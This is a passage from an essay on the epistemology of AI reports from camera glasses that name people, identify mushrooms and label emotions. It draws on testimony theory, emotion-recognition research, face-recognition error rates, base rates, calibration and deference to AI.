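Freiman and Miller would put the spoken sentence in a category between instruments and speakers. They deny that a device must be capable of insincerity to assert anything. If an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, they see no good reason to say otherwise when a computer produces the same message over the same loudspeaker. They call a device's verbal output quasi-testimony if its designers made it closely resemble testimony in how people experience it, and if it conforms to a standard like the one that would apply to a human speaker in that context. People can then have quasi-trust in the device, based on what it is supposed to do and not merely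 on its track record.

"He's angry" easily meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on the maker. People expect a friend who says this to have noticed something about the man. If the maker tested its assistant only on actors' posed expressions, the sentence sounds like testimony but falls short of that standard. The score is harder to classify. Freiman and Miller exclude measurements that a person has to interpret, and most buyers would not know what 0.71 is a fraction of. But their category may include read-outs that people can take in at once, and they count the date printed on a photograph as quasi-testimony even though it is only digits. "Angry 0.71" could therefore start as a measurement and become quasi-testimony as users got used to it, without becoming more accurate.

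Freiman later proposed a separate category, technology-based belief. Such a belief comes from a device, as an instrument-based belief does, but the device has already put its content into words, as a speaker would. According to Iizuka, the motive is that theories of instruments describe how people get from a dial to a belief, and barely cover outputs that are already sentences. The spoken report clearly belongs in the new category. The display, which is half word and half number, could fit either category. If the maker replaced it with a red bar, the wearer's belief would be instrument-based, and it is not obvious why that change should alter the kind of justification her belief needs.

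Freiman has also defined "AI-testimony". As Bell reports it, the output must state or imply a proposition, no human may be directly involved in producing it, and it must strike people much as human testimony does. Bell objects with the case of a student who gets several essays on the fall of the Soviet Union from language models, picks one and hands it in. Her professor realises that a model wrote it and still learns something from it. Because the student chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony under this definition, but a theory of AI-testimony ought to cover such cases.

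### Taking the word at face value

Iizuka prefers to classify beliefs by what the user does with the output. If she takes it at face value, she regards the source as a testifier. If she uses it to reach a different conclusion, she regards the source as an instrument. People can do either with human speakers too. In one of his examples, a man who speaks ordinary English sees all colours reversed, so he says that the clear sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him correctly concludes from this that the sky is blue. In a well-known anecdote, the investor Joseph Kennedy hears a shoeshine boy recommend shares, concludes that prices are about to fall, and sells his own.

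A wearer who hears "he's angry" and believes it takes the assistant at face value. Whether she is justified depends on how reliable the assistant is and how well she filters out its mistakes. Another wearer may have noticed that the assistant says "angry" whenever somebody is concentrating, so when she hears "he's angry", she believes that the man is concentrating. Iizuka applies the same conditions to her as to somebody reading a clock that runs ten minutes fast. A system that consistently mistakes concentration for anger can give her knowledge while misleading the first wearer.

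The score gives users more than one way to take the output at face value. A user who reads "angry 0.71" and believes that the man is angry has accepted the word and ignored the number. Another who believes there is a 71% chance that he is angry has accepted both, which is a mistake if the score only reflects how well "angry" fits compared with the other emotions on the list. An experienced user might know that this product's scores run high in bright sun and conclude very little.

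Iizuka points out that interpreting people in this way can be disrespectful because it treats a speaker as a gauge. Repeatedly asking somebody slightly different versions of the same question to learn their quirks would also be rude. Neither worry applies to present AI systems, so users are freer to experiment with them. For this to help ordinary buyers, makers would need to publish what kinds of mistakes a system tends to make, as well as how many. A wearer trying to interpret the system's reports would find "often labels concentration as anger" more useful than an accuracy figure.

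### A human witness as a model

Bell would rather model AI systems as human testifiers than coin categories for them. The method borrows Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. In Bell's adapted version, an inference from the human to the AI is sound under three conditions:

1. The two have observable features in common.
2. In the human case, those features cause or ground the property that interests us, such as being worth deferring to.
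3. No known difference between the two would break that connection in the AI.

Bell's main example comes from Amber Ross, who starts from John Hardwig's minimal conditions for deferring to an expert whose reasoning is opaque. The layperson has not done the reasoning herself, is not capable of doing it, and cannot assess the evidence. On the woodland path, a wearer who knows nothing about fungi meets these conditions for "chanterelle". If she is sighted, she does not meet them for "angry", because she can judge the man's face for herself. A blind wearer comes closer to meeting them, though he can still listen to the man's voice. Whether the report is spoken or given as a score makes no difference here, because the conditions concern what the user could find out without it.

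The third condition can rule out an inference from agreement among AI systems. When human experts disagree, a layperson may reasonably consider their track records, their interests and whether most other experts take the same side. Bell applies the same tests to competing AI systems. Track records carry over, but agreement does so less well, since the systems may have been trained on the same photographs, much as witnesses may all have read the same newspaper.

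The method is of limited help in interpreting the score. Bell compares an output marked as highly confident to an expert's assertion, so "angry 0.71" might resemble a friend's "he's probably angry". Whether the number should be read that way depends on how developers trained and adjusted the system. Bell calls such questions "hard" and concedes that a human model helps with them only indirectly, by clarifying what role the system is playing.

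### Names without conditions

Suppose the woman bought her glasses this morning and they report, for the first time, that a stranger is angry. Anti-reductionists about testimony would say she may believe the report if the glasses can testify and she has no reason for doubt. Sosa's account of instruments requires a reliable device and a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is reliable. She could act on either answer, though both may be wrong.

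The new categories give her much less guidance. Duede argues that the old grounds fail and points to a promising line of research, but he doesn't say what would be sufficient. Freiman and Miller require quasi-testimony to meet a standard, but they don't say what that standard would be for emotion words. Iizuka notes that there has been no substantive discussion of when technology-based beliefs are justified or count as knowledge. His own proposal gives conditions, but he takes them from existing theories of testimony and instruments. Bell complains more generally that somebody choosing between two AI systems learns nothing about which to trust from a better definition of what they produce.

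Defenders can reply that researchers sometimes need a name for something before they can study it. Bell grants that the concept of epistemic injustice, which Miranda Fricker developed in 2007, made a large and productive body of research possible. But a new category is justified only if it leads to a judgement that people would miss using the old ones.

Stability under retraining might give AI reports a category of their own. It is reasonable to ask whether a learned system would give the same report if it were retrained, and its maker can find out by experiment. The same test can't be run on a witness, who can't live her life again, or on a mercury thermometer, which has no training to repeat. Suppose a pair of glasses displays an emotion word beside a man's face, and retraining the system by the same procedure often changes the word from "angry" to "tired". The word then depends partly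 on accidents of training. A wearer who learned this would have a defeater for her belief about the man's emotion, even if every version had the same overall accuracy. Regulators could require makers to publish how often retrained versions disagree, and makers could program the glasses to show no emotion word when they do.

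## Whether identities, emotions and object labels are there to be measured

Even if every retrained version of the glasses displays "angry" beside the man on the path, the word could still be wrong. Checking it requires a way to tell whether he was angry that doesn't rely on the glasses. The instrument view depends on such checks, which are easy for his name, harder for his mushrooms, and perhaps impossible for his mood.

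### A name

"Peter Lund" is the right name for the man on the path if he is the person in the photograph on file and that person's name is Peter Lund. Neither fact depends on how his face looks to anyone. If he has an identical twin, everyone who meets the brothers may confuse them, but only one of them posed for the photograph.

People can check both facts without studying his face. He can say who he is or show a passport, and fingerprints can distinguish him from his twin. Records contain mistakes, but a wrong entry usually conflicts with other records, and an official can correct it. Two men may share a name, which makes it less informative, but it is still correct for each of them.

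Developers of face recognition can therefore know the right answers before they start testing. The Otago researchers filmed the participants themselves, so they knew who each person was without asking onlookers. Captioned photographs collected from the web will include some wrong names, but these are mistakes about a matter of fact. Because testers know who the people are, they can measure how often a system mistakes one person for another, which they call its false match rate.

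### Cake or container

An object label is true only relative to a list of categories. The thing in the man's basket is food, a mushroom and a chanterelle, and a specialist might want to know which species of chanterelle. Somebody has to choose the categories and how fine they are, but after that opinion matters much less. Given the biologists' categories, the mushroom either belongs to a species or doesn't, and an expert can usually tell.

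Labels for everyday objects are less clear-cut. Treccani's *How machines see the world* describes how companies pay online workers a few cents per image to label training images. Depending on the task, a worker says whether a picture contains a cat, draws a box around a dog, traces the outline of every object, or decides whether a building is a museum or a hospital. In some tasks, workers choose adjectives, such as "cold" or "hot" for a scene.

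Treccani quotes notes that an annotator, Adela Barriuso, published in 2012. When she saw a cake in a transparent container, she wrote "container", because her rule was to ignore anything behind glass or plastic. Another annotator could just as reasonably have written "cake". Barriuso couldn't decide whether the furniture in a laboratory was "lab tables" or "work benches", and she generally skipped pictures that looked difficult. She admitted that she wasn't sure her rules were right. A system trained on her labels might correctly tell a blind man looking for dessert that there is a container on the table, but not that there is a cake in it.

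That kind of disagreement is a difference in rules. Annotators also make plain mistakes, since most of these jobs require no special knowledge, and someone who has never picked a mushroom may have to label one. Companies can hide images that an expert has already labelled among the tasks, have workers rate one another's answers, or collect several labels for each image and compare them. Treccani says the last method is the most popular. It works well against slips, but not against mistakes that most people make. If three annotators independently choose between two labels, and each has a probability p of being right, then the majority is right with probability

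p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When each of three annotators independently has a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if a poisonous lookalike fools most people, so that each annotator has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single annotator.

Wrong labels distort tests as well as training. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs of mushrooms, and annotators have labelled 60 jack-o'-lanterns as chanterelles. A system that identified every mushroom correctly would score 94%, while one that made exactly the annotators' mistakes would score 100%. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which label errors and fresh annotation changed the ranking of image-recognition systems. For mushrooms, the remedy is to test the system on specimens that a mycologist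 has identified, though this is expensive.

### How often angry people scowl

Emotion labels have usually been checked against the judgment of somebody looking at a photograph of a face. That would be good enough if faces reliably showed what people feel, as many psychologists and technology companies assumed. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists published a long review of the evidence for this assumption.

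*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It drew on an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% across emotions. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. At that rate, a system that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss about three in four cases, even if it detected every scowl.

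The wearer needs the opposite figure, how often a scowling person is angry. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies did not report the data needed to work this out. They say that people also scowl when confused or concentrating. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the kind of smile that psychologists have associated with genuine happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than how happy the fighter said he was. *From seeing to showing* notes that people may also, for social reasons, show a face that contradicts their feelings.

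The assumption seemed safe because, in many experiments, people had done well at matching photographs of posed faces to a short list of emotion words. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that adults give the expected answer about 80% of the time on one standard set of photographs. But the people in such photographs were probably not feeling the emotion, and agreement falls when participants can use their own words. Barrett and colleagues add that the matching method has even produced apparent support for invented emotions with invented expressions.

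Faces are still some evidence of emotion, since people scowled in anger more often than chance would predict. The figures also cover only particular facial movements, whereas a person on the path would take in the man's posture and notice if he had just kicked over his basket. A vision-language model can use those clues too, so the 2019 figures do not show how well it can judge emotion.

### Better than a second expert

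Recent models are good at predicting what observers will say about a face. Hallmen and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 2,500 portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions, from 0 for absent to 7 for maximal. The researchers measured agreement between two raters with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

Here O_ij is the share of portraits that one rater scores i and the other scores j, and E_ij is the share expected if their ratings were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Large disagreements count most because the formula squares the differences between scores.

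Agreement among the experts was only 0.20 across all 40 emotions, and 0.47 on the five where they agreed most, which included anger. One expert rated a portrait 7 for relief, while two others rated it 0. When the models wrote out their ratings as text, their agreement with the experts averaged 0.43 on the five emotions. The average rose to 0.55 when the researchers instead asked a separate yes/no question about each emotion and used the probability that the model gave to "yes". With this method, every model agreed with individual experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

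A stricter comparison uses the average of three experts' ratings to predict the fourth's, which gives 0.56. The models averaged 0.54 in the same comparison, and only one of the eleven beat the three experts, so the models perform much like a small panel of observers.

But the faces were computer-generated, so there was no anger to detect. A model can therefore do better than an expert at rating anger on this test without detecting anyone's emotion. Hallmen and colleagues themselves say that the ratings record how observers perceive an expression, not what anybody felt.

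### When the labels measure something else

Psychologists often want to measure things they can't observe directly, so they test for construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. For example, they check that a measure of anxiety agrees with other evidence of anxiety and isn't affected by things it should ignore, such as reading speed. An AI system's high score against a set of labels doesn't establish either of these if the labels record something else.

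The clearest recent example comes from speech. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast clips that listeners had labelled for activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive). They then tested the models on monologues that listeners had also labelled and whose speakers had rated their own feelings just after talking. On their measure, 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no agreement. For activation, the audio model scored 0.48 against the listeners' labels but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings.

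Better training on the same labels could not have fixed this. Agreement between the listeners' labels and the speakers' own activation ratings was about −0.04, so a model that copied the listeners perfectly would have given no information about how excited the speakers felt. Valence was more predictable, at about 0.3, rising to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model judged that the topic mattered to the speakers personally.

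Speakers and listeners agreed much better in a second collection of recordings, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. These speakers were acting, and they rated themselves after watching their own recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delayed rating probably explains the difference, which makes sense, since someone watching a recording of herself is partly an observer too.

A study of people working with robots found a similar gap. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 describe the emotions of people in 36 videos as a robot handed them objects. They converted its descriptions and those of human observers into vectors, and the average similarity was 0.86 on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In a second experiment, 40 people assembled bags of sweets with a robot that was sometimes made to stop too far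 away. The similarity between Gemini's descriptions and what these people said they felt was only 0.69.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at describing how people appear than how they feel, but they acknowledge that the two experiments involved different tasks and that participants reported their feelings only after each delivery. The scores are also hard to interpret. In the first experiment, a bare list of the objects in view, with no emotion words, scored 0.77 against the observers' descriptions of emotion, so a score of 0.69 doesn't mean that Gemini was right 69% of the time.

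Systems can also respond to features that have nothing to do with emotion. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* reports that commercial software analysing videos of 158 people misclassified some people's eyebrow shape or makeup as sadness, and naturally large eyes as fear. The researchers found these errors by manually inspecting recordings with implausibly high values, whereas someone wearing glasses built on the same software would see only the word "sad".

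### The case for reading faces

Defenders of the technology have evidence that uses people's own reports of their feelings, rather than onlookers' labels, as the right answer. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. The participants also reported what they felt, choosing from 34 emotions. The average facial reaction to each video predicted the average reported feelings well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Some of the researchers work for Hume AI, which has a commercial facial-expression model.

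The correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14 when they used a single person's recording. Even these figures show how well one face predicts what viewers felt on average, which is different from what that person felt. Cowen and colleagues give a formula for how much averaging helps. If one recording captures a share s of the relevant variation, N recordings capture

1 / (1 + (1 − s) / (Ns))

In the American data s was 0.145, so eighteen faces would capture about 75%. A film studio could therefore learn a lot from a test audience, but the woman on the path can see only one face. Also, unlike a man picking mushrooms, the participants had been told to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings.

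Pain provides a stronger case for reading an individual's inner state. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* describes an experiment that compared faked pain with real pain, which the researchers caused with cold and so knew to be real. A classifier distinguished the two from people's faces with 85% accuracy, while trained observers reached 55%. A system that only reproduced onlookers' judgments could not have beaten them by so much. Learned systems can therefore sometimes detect something about a person's inner state that other people miss.

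The same test would be difficult to run for anger. Cold hurts nearly everyone, but an insult that enrages one person may amuse or embarrass another, so researchers can't be sure they have produced anger. They usually have to ask, and people sometimes misjudge or misreport their feelings.

Self-reports, faces, voices and heart rates had not converged on anger when Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence. In anger, the skin's electrical conductance may go up, go down or stay the same, and brain patterns that distinguish anger in one study fail to do so in the next. These measures may yet converge. A defender could point out that scientists developed good thermometers by comparing imperfect ones, but early thermometers at least agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, and emotion research has no such fixed points.

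So the man may be angry, and may know it, even though nobody has a standard good enough to calibrate a device against. The lack of such a standard undermines the comparison with a thermometer, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about his mood.

Some researchers avoid the problem by making narrower claims. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, separate three questions that others have treated as one: how people produce expressions, how accurately others read the emotion behind them, and how others respond to the outward appearance, whatever the person feels. Face software may do well on the third question while failing on the second. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* used such software to track changes in how people's faces looked, without claiming that these changes revealed their feelings. Similarly, Brooks, Kim and colleagues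 (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, used ratings from 5,833 people in six countries to train a network that predicts the meanings people attribute to facial movements.

### "Most people would say he looks angry"

On this more modest reading, the glasses predict how people in general would judge the man's expression, so "angry" can be correct even when he is calm. This could still be useful to a blind man giving a talk. He may want to know that his audience looks bored, whatever they feel, because sighted speakers adjust to the same cue. A sighted wearer gains less, since she can already see how the man looks.

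The opinion also belongs to particular people. English speakers in India labelled the clips that trained one of the networks in Cowen and colleagues' study. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers have called fear. A display that shows only "afraid" leaves out whose opinion it is. Those people haven't seen the man on the path, so the word isn't their testimony about him.

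The instrument view therefore fits some of the three words on the display better than others. It fits the name best, because whether the name is right depends on a fact about the man that people can check. It fits "chanterelle" nearly as well if the maker has tested the system on specimens identified by experts, and less well if the answers counted as correct came from workers who were guessing. It fits "angry" only if the system is measuring how the man looks to a certain group of people.

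A maker who wants to claim more should have to test the system on people for whom there is some independent evidence of what they feel, and report individual results as well as averages. The European Union already bans emotion recognition in some contexts. Where it remains legal, regulators could require the displayed wording to match the test. If the system was tested only against observers' labels, the glasses should display "looks angry to most people we asked", with the group named in the settings.

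## How much a tested error rate supports a single report

Testers can know the right answers for names and species, so they can publish how often a system gets them wrong. But the woman on the path has a single label, and an error rate for thousands of photographs doesn't by itself give the chance that this label is true.

### From a test to one label

Suppose her glasses can show a warning, "poisonous", beside a mushroom. The probability that a warning is true depends on three figures. The hit rate, h, is the share of poisonous mushrooms that get the warning. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless mushrooms that get it. The base rate, r, is the share of poisonous mushrooms among all those that users point the glasses at.

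A fraction rh of all these mushrooms are poisonous and get the warning, and a fraction (1 − r)f are harmless and get it anyway. The chance that a warning is true is therefore

P(poisonous | warning) = rh / (rh + (1 − r)f)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

If 100 of 10,000 mushrooms are poisonous, a system with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% will warn about 95 of the poisonous mushrooms and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 590 warnings, or about 16%, are right. The maker could still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy because the system classifies 9,500 mushrooms correctly, although a system that never gave a warning would be 99% accurate.

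A warning raises the chance that the mushroom is poisonous from 1% to 16%. The mushroom is still probably harmless, but a 16% chance of poison is ample reason not to eat it. If no warning appears, the chance falls from 1% to about 1 in 1,900.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If 5% of the mushrooms were poisonous, half the warnings would be right, and if 20% were, 83% would be right. The share of correct warnings reaches 95% only when half the mushrooms are poisonous. A tester might well use equal numbers of poisonous and edible mushrooms, and the share of correct warnings in that test would be far too high for the woods.

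This is a problem for a simple reliabilist. The classifier is right about 95% of mushrooms, but the wearer forms her belief by trusting a warning, and only 16% of its warnings in this wood are correct. An anti-reductionist about testimony might let her accept the warning at once, but she has a defeater once she learns these figures.

She may also find it hard to tell which base rate applies. Poisonous species might make up 1% of the mushrooms in the wood, a smaller share of those in an experienced forager's basket, and a much larger share of the yellow, funnel-shaped ones. The hit rate can also vary between species. If 90 of the 100 poisonous mushrooms belong to species the system never misses and the other 10 are jack-o'-lanterns, it could miss half the jack-o'-lanterns and still have a hit rate of 95%. Someone looking at a possible chanterelle needs the hit rate for jack-o'-lanterns, which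 would be 50%.

### A name from a million faces

When a system searches for a stranger's face, each comparison with a face on file is another chance of a false match. Suppose the file holds one million people and the false match rate is one in a million per comparison. Suppose also that the system finds 99% of the people who are on file, and that there is an even chance the stranger is on file.

On average, each search produces about 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 false match. It produces 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 correct matches. If the system returns every name that clears its threshold, the share of returned names that are right is

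0.495 / (0.495 + 1) ≈ 33%

At a passport gate, the same software would compare each traveller with only one photograph, so about one acceptance in a million would be wrong even if half the travellers were impostors.

Glasses may display only the best match, which improves the odds. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the chance that a search for somebody who isn't on file returns at least one wrong name:

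FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

FPIR is the false positive identification rate, FMR is the false match rate for one comparison, and N is the number of faces on file. In this example the formula gives 63%. If the right face always outscores the wrong ones when it clears the threshold, about 61% of the names on the display would be correct.

When targets are rare, most alerts can be false even with a short list. In Grother's example, a casino has 500 known cheats on file and uses the same false match rate of one in a million. An innocent visitor triggers a false alert only once in 2,000 searches, but 10,000 visitors a day produce five false alerts. If one real cheat comes in and the system catches him, five of the day's six alerts are wrong.

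An app's matches are much more reliable when its list contains only its owner's friends and family. With 20 faces on file and a far worse false match rate of one in 10,000, it would misname about one stranger in 500. Most of the people its owner meets at home are on the list, so the base rate also makes a match more likely to be correct.

These calculations assume that every comparison has the same false match rate, and the formula for FPIR also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Both assumptions can fail, because some faces resemble many of those on file while others resemble none. False matches may therefore cluster in a few searches. Several video frames of the same man are not independent either. If poor light makes him look like Peter Lund in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, so ten agreeing frames are much weaker evidence than ten separate tests.

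NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) adds that some search algorithms adjust each score in light of the other faces on file, and some search a specially built index, rather than simply making N separate comparisons. For some algorithms, the false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the file grows. Testers can't work out such a system's false alarms from one-to-one results, so they have to measure them in actual searches.

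### What NIST has measured

The false match and miss rates in the million-face example are ordinary. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm ranked just above the middle of more than 350 missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

The best algorithms do far better. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* gives results from an earlier NIST test that searched 12 million police mugshots. The most accurate competitor missed 0.12% of the people on file at a false positive identification rate of 0.3%. If each search behaved like 12 million separate comparisons, this would mean about one false match in four billion comparisons. If the person had an even chance of being on file, about 99.7% of the alerts would be right. If only one passer-by in a thousand were on file, about 25% would be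 right.

Developers have kept competing since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many benchmark, though this is the company's own claim. Grother says a search will succeed every time if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is on file in a photograph that isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. He still lists caveats, including twins, covered faces and differences between demographic groups.

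To illustrate the progress, he put a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people's and searched for it using later, more awkward photographs. Algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even from a picture in full profile, but another photograph did not return it in the top 50. He lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injury as the main remaining sources of error. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when their stored photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

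A glance through camera glasses can easily fall outside the conditions of a test. The man may be far away, half turned and under trees. Both kinds of error rise as a head turns away from the camera. Two different people can also get a high similarity score when an image is tiny, such as 32 by 24 pixels, so the wearer may get a wrong name when she would have expected "Unknown".

Good photographs don't remove the differences in error rates between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to faces that are anatomically similar, and notes that an algorithm may mistake people from one group for each other more often if its training data included too few of them. Misses depend more on photography. A badly lit picture of somebody with dark skin, or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person, can cause a miss.

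False match rates can differ more than 200-fold between demographic groups. Grother shows results for a 2023 algorithm that used the same threshold for everyone. It falsely matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. If a file held 1,000 Polish men in that age range, roughly one search in 16 for another such man would produce a false match. If it held 1,000 Nigerian women over 65, each search for another such woman would produce about 14 false matches on average.

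The gap in error rates between groups varies widely from one algorithm to another. In NIST's search tests, one algorithm gave false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another gave no group more than three times the Eastern European women's rate. Part of such a gap comes from the makeup of the file, because a group with more faces on file has more chances to produce a false match. But a group that makes up a minority of the file can still have the higher error rate. In one of NIST's hypothetical examples, a file holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the algorithm confuses women with each other 100 times as often as it confuses men with each other. About 18% of searches for women who aren't on file then return a wrong name, compared with 0.8% for men.

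A buyer who sees only the average error rate can't tell how well it supports the name the system gives for a particular face. NIST recommends that operators test the system in the setting where they will use it and set the threshold for the group with the most false alarms. This threshold protects that group, but the system will miss more people overall.

### When a score can be trusted

The system computes a score from this particular photograph, so the score seems to give the wearer information about it that the average error rate does not. Whether the wearer can use the score depends on how well the system is calibrated. To check this, testers take all the labels the system scored at about 0.9 and count how many were correct. If about 90% were, the system is well calibrated at that level.

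Developers can correct scores that run too high or too low. One common method divides every number in the softmax by the same constant, T:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 pulls the scores closer together, so the highest one falls. The categories keep their order, so the system picks the same label. Developers choose T using labelled photographs kept out of training.

A score can be well calibrated without being informative. In a wood where 1% of mushrooms are poisonous, a system that gave every mushroom a 1% chance of being poisonous would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the poisonous ones from the safe ones.

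Calibration can also fail when a system moves somewhere new, even if its camera and network work properly. Suppose the maker calibrated the poison warning on photographs of which half showed poisonous mushrooms. In that set, nine poisonous mushrooms score 0.9 for every harmless one that does. In a wood with 99 harmless mushrooms for every poisonous one, the ratio at that score falls to nine poisonous for every 99 harmless, so the real chance of poison is about 8%. The maker can correct for this if it knows the new base rate. The problem is harder when the mushrooms themselves look different, because of wet caps, evening light or a species the system has no category for. Then the maker needs new labelled photographs to find out how likely poison is at a score of 0.9.

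Face similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the man is Peter Lund. NIST points out that some developers use that scale, while others use 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000. Suppliers can work out how often false alarms occur at each threshold and file size, but they often rely on their own trials. If an operator searches for people from a group that those trials left out, the false alarm rate may be much higher than the supplier's figure.

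A vision-language model can write "I'm 90% sure", but it generates those words the same way as the rest of its answer, so the stated confidence needs its own test. Testers would have to collect many reports containing that phrase and count how many are true. They would need separate counts for names, objects and moods, and would have to repeat the test in poor light.

A model's words may not convey everything it has computed. In Hallmen and colleagues' portrait study, the probabilities models gave to "yes" matched the experts better than the models' written ratings did, but this doesn't show how often a model is right when it says it is "90% sure." A user who has no such count for her own app should treat the phrase as cautious wording and not use the number in a calculation.

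### What the user's own judgement adds

Even without a usable score, a wearer can reject reports that look wrong to her. Iizuka's formula for the share of the remaining reports that are true, ab/(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)), is the mushroom formula with different letters. Here a is the base rate, the chance that an output is true, b is her hit rate, and 1 − b is her false alarm rate. In his example, filtering raised the share of true reports from 60% to 93%.

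For the poison warning, a in the formula should be 16%, the share of warnings that are true, not the 95% hit rate. If a user sorts true warnings from false ones with 90% success, about 63% of the warnings they accept would be true.

It also assumes that she is as good at spotting false outputs as at recognising true ones. With lookalikes she may not be, because the feature that fooled the classifier can fool her too. Suppose 60% of outputs are true and she accepts 90% of those, but also half of the false ones. Then 73% of the outputs she accepts are true, compared with 93% if she accepted only a tenth of the false ones.

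Iizuka also doubts that people's skill at filtering what others tell them carries over to AI outputs. An AI system may not give the signs of error that people have learned to notice in each other. Users may also unconsciously think of a program as a person and so apply the wrong filter. A user's confidence that she can spot errors is therefore a poor substitute for measuring b on each task.

### Replacing her evidence or weighing the report with it

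If the system is much better than she is, perhaps she shouldn't filter its reports at all. Linda Zagzebski has defended a view of this kind about human authorities, called preemptionism. It holds that an authority's judgement replaces a layperson's own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) considers the same view about AI systems that are reliable and know more than their users.

The main argument for deferring to the system is based on track records. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and its user 70%, on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the user wrong in 28.5% of cases, and the user is right and the system wrong in 3.5%, so the system is right in 89% of their disagreements. If the user can't tell which disagreements she is right about, she will make more mistakes by sometimes siding with herself than by always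 deferring.

Lange nevertheless rejects replacement. Users may assume that such a successful system has already taken their own reasons into account when it hasn't. An AI system also shows none of the hesitation that can reveal a human expert's doubts, and it may give no reasons to put in place of the ones the user has set aside. Lange proposes that its output should count as one reason among the user's others. She should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

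1. The question lies outside the area in which testers have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of the four conditions holds, she defers to the report and her own opinion changes nothing. In practice, this is closer to replacing her opinion with the report than to weighing the two. If one of the conditions does hold, the rule doesn't determine how much the report should still count.

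The mushroom warning gives a better argument for weighing. If a wearer lets the word "poisonous" replace everything she knows, she will ignore how rare poisonous mushrooms are here and be nearly certain of a warning that has a 16% chance of being true. A preemptionist can correctly answer that a source whose warnings are usually false is no authority on poison. But the wearer needs the base rate to discover that the warnings are usually false, so she can't discard all her own evidence before deciding whether to defer.

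Suppose she then notices that the mushrooms are growing in a cluster on a stump, which her close-up photograph didn't show. If this is ten times as common among poisonous mushrooms in that wood as among harmless ones, the odds of poison rise from 95:495 to 950:495, or about 66%. This update is valid only if the stump adds information that the system hadn't already used. If the photograph had shown the stump and the classifier had responded to it, she would be counting the same clue twice. The track-record argument is strongest when the system has all the evidence she has and is better at judging it.

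Whether she should defer to the system on a name depends on whom she is looking at. Grother reports that face recognition is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially people who are tired, untrained or short of time. People may do better at recognising those they know well, telling twins apart, and spotting a small feature that rules out a match. She should defer to a good system on whether a stranger looks like the photograph of Peter Lund, but keep her own view if Peter is her neighbour. In both cases, she can consider what the camera couldn't record, such as the news that Peter is abroad this week.

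She can do this only if she knows what information the system used. Lange thinks few current systems would qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and a way for users to learn when one of the four conditions applies. Glasses that name people could help by showing how many faces are on file.

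## How people in fact treat what the system reports

Someone wearing face-recognition glasses may know how accurate they are and how many faces are on file, yet think of neither when a name appears beside a stranger. Experiments can show how people use AI reports and give some sign of whether they treat them as sight, as readings or as someone's word. People who treat a report as a reading should care how accurate the device is. If they treat it as someone's word, they should care who is speaking, how sure the speaker sounds and what reasons the speaker gives. If it works like sight, they shouldn't need to weigh it against what they see for themselves.

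### Descriptions that blind users can't check by looking

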